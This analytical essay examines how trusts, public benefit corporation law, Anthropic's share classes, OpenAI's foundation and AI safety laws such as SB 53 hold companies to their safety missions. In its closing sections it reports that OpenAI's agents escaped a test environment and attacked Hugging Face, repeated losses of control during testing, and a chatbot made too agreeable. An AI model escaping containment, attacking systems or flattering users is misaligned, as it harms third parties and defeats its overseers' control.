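Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing, has long campaigned on environmental issues and was among the best-known B Corps. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family owned the whole company, and by 2022 they wanted to decide what would happen to it after them. A buyer might have dropped the mission, and Chouinard thought a stock market listing would put too much pressure on the company to make short-term profits.

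In September 2022 the family gave Patagonia, worth about $3 billion, to a trust and a nonprofit. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting shares, which made up 2% of the total. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds the protection of nature, received the other 98%, which carried no votes. Profits that the company does not reinvest go to Holdfast as dividends. The trust elects the directors, so nobody can take over Patagonia unless the trust agrees to sell its shares.

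The trust locks in who controls Patagonia, but not each of its promises. In 2024 the company told 90 customer service workers to move closer to one of seven cities or leave, and later cut 41 jobs. It also replaced its goal of carbon neutrality by 2025 with one of net-zero emissions by 2040, which is later but arguably stricter. The trust did not prevent any of these decisions, and may well have supported them.

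Patagonia's new structure has not yet faced a severe test. The company has no outside shareholders like those who pressed Etsy and BP to change course, partly by design. But the structure is only four years old, and Ben & Jerry's independent board would have looked equally secure in 2004, four years after the sale to Unilever.

### When an outside enforcer helps

An identity should last longer if someone who does not share management's incentives can make the company honour it. The five histories give this idea some support, but the kind of power that person has matters a great deal.

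| Company | Outside enforcer | Main power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy | B Lab | Withdrawing a certificate | Certification ended 32 months after the listing |
| Ben & Jerry's | Independent board | Blocking decisions about the brand | Open conflict after 21 years, and most directors gone after 25 |
| BP | Shareholders | Replacing directors | Target weakened after 30 months and abandoned after 54 |
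| Boeing | The FAA | Refusing or withdrawing permission to fly | Regulator approved an unsafe design, then grounded it after two crashes |
| Patagonia | Purpose trust | Electing directors and refusing a sale | Mission intact after four years |

Ben & Jerry's kept its identity much longer than Etsy or BP kept their promises, and it had a stronger enforcer. But it faced less pressure for most of that time. Its sales were about 2% of Unilever's, so Unilever gave up little by deferring to the Ben & Jerry's board, whereas BP's target would have shrunk its main business by more than a third. How long each promise lasted may therefore have depended at least as much on the gain from breaking it as on the enforcer's power.

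Comparing Ben & Jerry's at two different times avoids some of this problem. Its contract was largely the same in 2005 as in 2022, but by 2022 the board was taking positions that created political trouble for Unilever, its parent. Unilever overrode the board, which led to a lawsuit and cost it $25 million, and the conflict continued. This is fairly good evidence that the board made retreat more expensive. It is also evidence that the added expense was too small to prevent retreat once Unilever had a strong reason for it.

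Boeing is the clearest case in which a powerful enforcer was not enough. The FAA had more formal power than B Lab or the Ben & Jerry's directors, but it lacked the information to use that power in time. The Ben & Jerry's directors did know what their parent company was doing, but they could not take most of their complaints to court, and Magnum could rewrite the rules that decided who sat on the board.

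Patagonia's trust can enforce the mission by replacing the directors itself, without having to win a lawsuit. That should make it harder to wear down than a board that depends on a contract. But the arrangement also relies heavily on the people who oversee the trust, who include members of the Chouinard family and their advisers. If they came to believe that the mission required something quite different, there would be no ordinary shareholders to object, as there might be at another company.

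Timing affects how easy it is to create such an enforcer. Ben & Jerry's founders negotiated theirs while Unilever was still trying to persuade them to sell. Etsy could have changed its legal form before it listed, when it had far fewer shareholders to convince. By 2017, investors who wanted higher returns were pressing for changes of their own. The Chouinards still owned every share in 2022, so they could give the votes to a trust without asking anyone.

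## Public benefit corporations and the trusts above them

Patagonia's owners could give their votes to a trust because they held every share. Anthropic needed outside money, so its founders looked for a way to protect its mission while selling stock. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation (PBC) and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. OpenAI's business is also a PBC, with a charitable foundation above it.

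### What the law asks of directors

Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, created the PBC in 2013. Directors of a PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed at least once since 2021, when the charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

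The statute does not fix how much weight each interest should get. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Suppose Anthropic's directors released a model that slightly raised the risk of a biological attack, reasoning that it would also speed up medical research and keep a less careful rival from taking the lead. A court would very probably accept either that decision or a decision to hold the same model back at a cost of billions of dollars.

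The law permits directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to be cautious, which matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, and Gadinis says the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price.

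Amendments passed in 2020 protected directors further. Failing to balance the interests properly no longer counts as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so directors will rarely have to pay damages themselves. Owning the company's stock also does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they balance those interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. Each stake would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the company listed. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

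A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Unless its charter requires it, the company does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore allowed far more people to sue. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion, but shares worth $2 million are now enough.

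A lawsuit would still be hard to win because directors have so much discretion. No Delaware court appears to have made a PBC pursue its stated benefit in a reported decision, though directors may follow the duty without being sued. The people with standing are mostly investors, who are at least as likely to complain about lost profit as about a reckless release. Someone harmed by an AI model could not sue under this provision without owning shares.

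The trustees might not be able to sue either. The LTBT owns one share out of roughly 17 billion and cannot sell it or collect dividends on it, so it would be hard to argue that the share meets either threshold. Ben & Jerry's independent directors learned in court that authority over a mission does not always include the right to sue to protect it. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem unless another agreement gives them that right.

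### Becoming a PBC and ceasing to be one

When Delaware created the public benefit corporation, existing companies needed approval from 90% of their shares to convert. The state lowered this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Etsy gave up on converting in 2017, under the two-thirds rule. Veeva Systems, which makes software for the drug industry, had also listed as an ordinary corporation, in 2013. It converted in 2021, under the simple-majority rule.

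Veeva is one of a small number of listed PBCs. Ortutay also names the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and notes that all of them are much smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI. They show that a PBC can raise money on the stock market, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a PBC would give up billions of dollars for its mission, since none of them sells anything that would require that choice.

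The 2020 amendments also made it easier to give up benefit corporation status, lowering the required vote from two-thirds to a majority. A company that controls its own stockholder vote can do so whenever its board agrees, without publicizing the change. Musk's AI company, xAI, was a benefit corporation under Nevada's similar law but had dropped that status by May 2024. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025.

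*The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by the law scholars Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, is the best-known empirical work on PBCs. It examines venture capital investment in these companies, not their conduct. They found that mainstream venture capital firms were willing to fund PBCs, though generally in smaller amounts. This suggests that a company can adopt a public mission without losing access to ordinary capital. It also suggests that professional investors do not expect the mission to cost them much, which may be bad news for people who want PBC status to constrain companies.

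Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) could lead some investors to discount its stock. Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Such a discount would not hold Anthropic to its promises, because it would apply as long as the company was a PBC, whether it kept or broke a particular safety commitment.

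### The trust as Anthropic announced it in 2023

Since stockholders are unlikely to enforce a safety mission in court, Anthropic tried to influence who sits on its board. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust could hold. The stock would let the trust elect and remove a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years.

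Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first group. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, as saying that picking five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

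The trust was slow to gain a majority on Anthropic's board and lost it the next month. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) describes a board of seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust. The trustees filled the last of their four seats in April 2026 by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of their directors resigned in May, and they had not replaced him by early October. That left them with three of the six sitting directors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

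Anthropic also gave stockholders a way to overrule the trustees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance sets out the three routes for amending the arrangement as they stood in 2023:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

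Anthropic described the supermajority route as a failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment more important. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, quotes a clause with several thresholds, one of which was 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock. It also says the failsafe might have been in a separate trust agreement. According to loops, the September 2026 charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust, so the mechanism had to be in that agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

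This secrecy weakens the LTBT as a commitment device. Customers and recruits can't tell how firmly the trust binds Anthropic unless they know what removing the trust would take. Anthropic gets little credit for the trust if they assume it is weak, but if they assume it is strong, they may be relying on a safeguard that the company could set aside.

### Five kinds of stock

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed in October 2026, sets out a new division of votes. The next table combines its description of each class with details from Lichtenberg.

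| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which has the only share | Electing and removing most directors, with a limit on one seat | No |
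| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, the co-founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic's stock and would own about 2% after giving away what they have pledged. The Class F share would still give them a majority of the general vote. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders in the founders' company.

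Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' Class E stock would give them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the LTBT.

The prospectus states that the trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and Stokel-Walker counts four of the seven seats as the trust's. Ortutay, however, writes that the trust elects only three directors by itself. Other stockholders elect three more, in a vote the co-founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control that committee.

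Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally expects companies to have independent directors on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, which can limit the trust's formal control of the board.

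The co-founders' majority could also affect whether Anthropic remains a PBC. By default, a Delaware company stops being a PBC if its board proposes the change and a majority of the votes support it. The Class F share alone would supply that majority, so the trust's directors would have to block the change on the board, and three of them would need a fourth vote to do so. However, Anthropic's charter may have a stricter requirement. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as stock that votes on "specified protections".

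### When the trustees object to a release

Suppose that Anthropic's management wants to release a new model in a month, and that the trustees consider it too dangerous.

The trustees would have to learn of the danger in time. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares to someone else. An ordinary product launch does not obviously require notice. But since April 2026 the trustees have been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and a critical review would strengthen their case.

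The trustees could not veto the release. Popular AI reports that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They could take their concerns to the directors, beginning with the board's safety and risk committee. KSL names the committee's members as Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust put on the board.

The board might not vote on the release at all. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such decisions. An even split among the directors would block a release that needs the board's approval, but would not stop one that management can make unless the board intervenes. Before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie, so an even split would have helped management in either case.

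If all seven directors did vote, the three elected by the trust might oppose the release while the three elected by the co-founders supported it, leaving the seventh to decide. If the seventh joined the trust's three, they would have the majority needed to stop the release and, if management resisted, dismiss the chief executive.

The trustees might also find that their own directors disagreed with them. They could probably remove those directors within days, because the trust holds the only Class T share and has no other holders to persuade. Finding good replacements would take longer. The seat that fell vacant in May 2026 was still empty about five months later, and this model is due out in one month. Even with three new directors, the trustees would have only three votes. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees would have to go to the trouble of removing directors and "may not be able to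 remove a majority".

Suppose instead that the seventh director sides with the trustees and the board blocks the release. The co-founders could then try to change the trust. If a threshold like the 85% in the earlier charter still applied, and the Class F share counted towards it, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes as well as their own. After the share sale, outside investors could not reach 85% without the co-founders, so they would no longer have the supermajority that Fortune (2026) described in June 2026 as a "kill switch". On Mowshowitz's reading, the co-founders need the employees rather than the investors to overrule the trust.

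It is hard to predict how employees would vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and they might refuse to help the co-founders weaken the body meant to protect it. The safety identity would then have some legal force, because it attracted the people who hold the deciding votes. But employees also own stock that could lose value if a major release were blocked. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board that had fired him.

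If the trustees lost every vote, they could resign and explain why, unless a duty of confidentiality prevented it. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, so their resignation would be widely reported. That would raise *q* in the earlier formula, the chance that customers, staff and officials notice a retreat and blame the company for it. The threat is fairly credible because the trustees have no stock to lose. Anthropic describes the LTBT as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". In this scenario, the check can make a release more embarrassing and damaging to the company, but it can prevent one only if the seventh director agrees.

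### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a 26% stake. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that this structure protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

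The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage because they oversee charities, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their not objecting. Stokel-Walker describes California's conditions, which let the foundation appoint and remove every director of the PBC. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

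Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, obtained a condition that changes the balancing duty of OpenAI's directors. When they decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the company's mission and disregard stockholders' financial interests. Delaware's ordinary rule for PBCs has no such exception, so directors who follow it can cite lost revenue as a reason to release a risky model.

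| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body above the company | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it can choose alone | Three of seven | All |
| Its financial stake | None | 26% |
| Can it halt a release directly? | No | Yes, through its safety committee |
| Outsiders with power to enforce the mission | Stockholders with $2 million of shares | Two attorneys general |

If the same dispute over a release arose at OpenAI, the committee could settle it in one meeting, but it would have to step in to do so. Under OpenAI's safety policy, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting for him then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

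The people who would have to step in are also close to the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, and Aprill says that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation, unlike Anthropic's trust, grows richer as the business does. OpenAI has kept some separation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's first trustees, who joined the foundation in September 2026. He can observe the PBC's board but has no vote on it.

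OpenAI's formal safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's, but its history gives reason to doubt that they would hold. In 2023 its nonprofit board used its full legal power to dismiss Altman, then had to take him back within days. According to the paper that Fortune reported on, Anthropic's structure is the better model of the two, but Anthropic has not solved the conflict between mission and profit.

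An attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose without owning stock, which removes one of the main weaknesses of PBC law. But attorneys general are elected politicians with many other duties, and they can renegotiate agreements. A critic of the structure told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes to the 2025 agreement if it had trouble selling shares at a good price.

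Private parties have had less success controlling OpenAI's structure. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he gave money for. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while his case continued, and OpenAI completed it that October. Musk also owned a rival lab, so he had commercial reasons to want OpenAI held back. The attorneys general did not have to show that anyone had made them a promise, and they obtained conditions that Musk had not obtained by seeking an injunction.

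### What the structure guards against

Defenders of Anthropic's arrangement worry mainly about pressure from shareholders. Activist investors with modest stakes pressed Etsy to cut costs and BP to produce more oil, and a frontier lab that delayed a valuable model could expect similar pressure. Such investors cannot outvote Anthropic's co-founders. The prospectus describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a vote.

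Critics reply that the co-founders are the people the mission is supposed to bind. They run the company, control the general vote, elect three directors and are expected to control the committee that must approve the seventh. This control protects whatever they want to do, including retreating from the company's commitments. Founder control is also too common to be much evidence of a commitment to safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Mark Zuckerberg has this kind of control at Meta.

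Who is right depends on where the pressure to retreat comes from. The Class F share is a strong defence against investors who want faster profits, but it also protects managers who decide to retreat because they believe they must keep up with less careful rivals. Anthropic removed its pause commitment nine months before it had any public shareholders, so they could not have forced the change. Its private investors might have wanted it, but the case at least shows that a lab can retreat without the pressure from public shareholders that the share was designed to resist.

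The trust was meant to deal with pressure from inside the company, and its membership affects how well it can do so. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such trustees might notice a conflict of interest or a careless process, but find it harder to reject management's technical judgement that a model is safe.

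The trust's position will improve as the co-founders leave. When the Class F share lapses, nobody will hold an automatic majority of the general vote, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL reports that directors will also begin serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. But Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the co-founders can name confidential, ranked successors, which could delay the handover for many years. If AI develops as quickly as Anthropic expects, the co-founders will still be in charge when the company makes its most dangerous decisions.

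## Laws that attach penalties to public safety claims

While trustees and directors enforce a safety mission from inside a company, a government can penalize the company from outside for contradicting its voluntary safety statements. It can pass a law that requires a developer to follow its own published policy, or use older laws against deception, which penalize false claims even if nobody required the company to make them.

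### Safety frameworks with legal force

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. A company that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks the law, even if it misled nobody.

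According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), with each new model the developer must publish the results of its risk assessments, disclose whether outside evaluators took part, and describe what it did to carry out the framework. It can redact trade secrets and details whose publication would weaken security. The final law does not require outside audits, though earlier proposals would have, according to Steptoe, another law firm.

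SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Before passing the bill, lawmakers exempted statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

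The law does much less to prevent a developer from openly revising its framework. The developer can change the framework at any time, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A lab could apparently drop a promise, act on the new text immediately and explain the change a few weeks later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The law firm Davis Polk says it will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments aligned the act with California's law and gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules under it. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*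 (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Those that sign the safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and send it to the European Commission's AI Office along with a report on each of their most capable models. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission checks whether signatories follow the code, but it fines companies for breaching the Act rather than the code.

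The next table compares the three. New York's penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | Framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California | Summaries, where publishing them helps to reduce risk |
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs |
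| What a change requires | New text and reasons within 30 days | Much the same as in California | New text and a changelog, sent to the AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When fines can begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for a frontier lab. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $68 billion, and a company with annual sales of that size could face an EU fine of about $2 billion. In the earlier example, a patient lab would keep a clear promise unless breaking it was worth more than about $1 billion. If the $2 billion fine were certain, it would raise that threshold to about $3 billion, well below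 the $5.4 billion that a three-month pause might cost. However, the Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost a lab far more than the fine.

### SB 53 in its first year

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required for such models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were required only if a model could also work by itself for long periods.

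Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes the second accusation. The Midas Project said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, but had not done so when it released its Astra models. Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty, but both show that the law now lets a watchdog argue that breaking a published framework is itself a violation. Before 2026, a watchdog could complain to an attorney general about a lab departing from its policy, but it had to argue under the laws against deception that the lab had misled people.

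In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Lawmakers had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

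### When a safety claim is a statement of fact

Under consumer-protection law, the test is whether a claim would mislead a reasonable customer. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the state's version, which covers any representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably" to that consumer's detriment. The state can seek up to $10,000 per violation by showing that the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, without proving that it meant to deceive anyone.

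Courts dismiss legal claims based on puffery, which is promotional talk too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A lab's statement that it had tested a model for eight weeks would be factual, because records could prove it false. A court would probably treat a statement that safety was at the heart of everything the lab did as puffery.

A promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company never intended to keep it, or stopped keeping it and let people think otherwise. A lab that sincerely promised to pause, changed its mind three years later and announced the change would probably not have deceived anyone in the legal sense.

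Securities law makes a similar distinction for statements to investors. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code before its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over violations of it. Shareholders sued, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for the company, describing such codes as "inherently aspirational". The court covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

Companies that back up their safety claims with figures are more exposed to liability. Massey Energy, a coal company, published low injury rates and told investors that safety came first. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors alleged that the figures were false. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

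Even a boast can be costly if the company knows facts that contradict it. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The US Securities and Exchange Commission said Boeing already knew its MCAS software was a safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, so no court ruled on whether the boast was too vague to break the law.

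Anthropic took on a larger liability when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. People who bought those shares can recover losses caused by a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that Anthropic intended to deceive them. Federal law gives companies some protection for their forecasts, but not in an initial public offering. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so if news that a safety claim was false pushed the shares 5% below the offer price, buyers could seek about $4 billion, thousands of times SB 53's maximum penalty.

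But investors can recover only if they have lost money. BP's shares rose when it first weakened its production target, and if Anthropic's shares also rose after it broke a safety promise, shareholders would have no loss to claim. Securities law is therefore most likely to punish a false safety claim after an accident or scandal, when the share price falls.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida, eight other states and California sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. They all allege that it misled people about safety and object to how it built or tested its products. Only the deception allegations depend on OpenAI having presented itself as safe, so a lab that had made no safety claims could still be sued over inadequate safeguards.

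| Suit | Allegations about what OpenAI said | Allegations about its products and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | It falsely presented ChatGPT as safe and adequately tested | It was negligent, and ChatGPT's design was defective |
| Eight states, October | It misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and known risks | It made ChatGPT too agreeable, so the chatbot could reinforce delusions |
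| California, November | It falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control | It tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards |

Florida's complaint has ten counts. The counts for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation depend most directly on what OpenAI said. Four others, for negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn, would remain even if OpenAI had made no safety claims. The rest include claims about children's data and public nuisance (harm to the community).

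One statement that Florida calls deceptive is OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission". On its own, that sounds much like Hewlett-Packard's ethics code. Florida has a better chance with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", because that claim describes what the product does. Florida also alleges that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for one week when proper testing would have taken months. If true, this would support the charge that OpenAI misrepresented its testing.

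The complaint also describes OpenAI's much more precise pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control advanced AI. Florida alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%, but does not include the pledge in its list of deceptive representations. The state may have doubted that people considered the pledge when deciding whether to use a chatbot. Consumer law protects promises that matter to customers, so it may not protect the commitments safety researchers care about most.

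The eight states that sued OpenAI in October were Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they were using a consumer-protection strategy that had already won $942 million from Meta. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

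California's case is closer to the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks address. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices.

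The first page of California's complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The unfair-competition law is far older than SB 53 and applies to almost any business. It also lets the attorney general sue over violations of other laws, so an unfair-competition case could include a violation of SB 53.

OpenAI disputes the states' account. It responded to the October suits by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that any new policies should apply to the whole industry. In response to California, it said the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified. OpenAI told Boone that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions.

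### Whether liability makes labs promise less

Liability gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer of them or word them more vaguely. Courts strengthen the incentive to be vague when they dismiss lawsuits over vague statements. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but lets the developer decide how firm its commitments are. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

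The suits also give companies a reason to say less about AI's dangers. Florida cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's warnings about human extinction as evidence that he knew the risks and released ChatGPT anyway. California points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A cautious lawyer might advise other labs to stop issuing such warnings. But California also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about its incidents, so staying silent carries some legal risk too.

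OpenAI's response to the February accusation is a more direct example. Once its framework had legal force, the company had a strong reason to favour the reading that required fewer safeguards. However, it might have argued for the same reading without SB 53. Clearer wording would also be useful to outsiders, even if it promised less.

In December 2025, Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept the RSP as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it. Some readers complained that they could not easily download or copy the framework from the website that hosted it.

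Anthropic may have wanted to keep its more ambitious promises out of a document that the state could enforce. A lab with two policies can use one to build its reputation while accepting legal responsibility only for the other. Anthropic may also have had practical reasons. The law requires material that earlier versions of the RSP did not treat in the same way, such as procedures for reporting incidents to the state, and a voluntary policy is easier to improve when changes don't all need legal review.

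Anthropic's public position on SB 53 is some evidence against the less flattering interpretation. Before the bill passed, Anthropic supported it and argued that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards than it required. A company trying to minimize its legal exposure would probably not have asked for that. Supporting the bill might have required little sacrifice, though, because Anthropic already published much of what the law would require and rivals would have to catch up.

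The RSP still carries legal risk even though it is separate from the compliance framework. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, and so do consumer protection and securities laws. If Anthropic falsely reported in the RSP that it had completed a test, it could face a penalty. But if it promised in the RSP to run a test next year and then openly withdrew the promise, SB 53 would not require it to run the test unless the compliance framework contained the same commitment.

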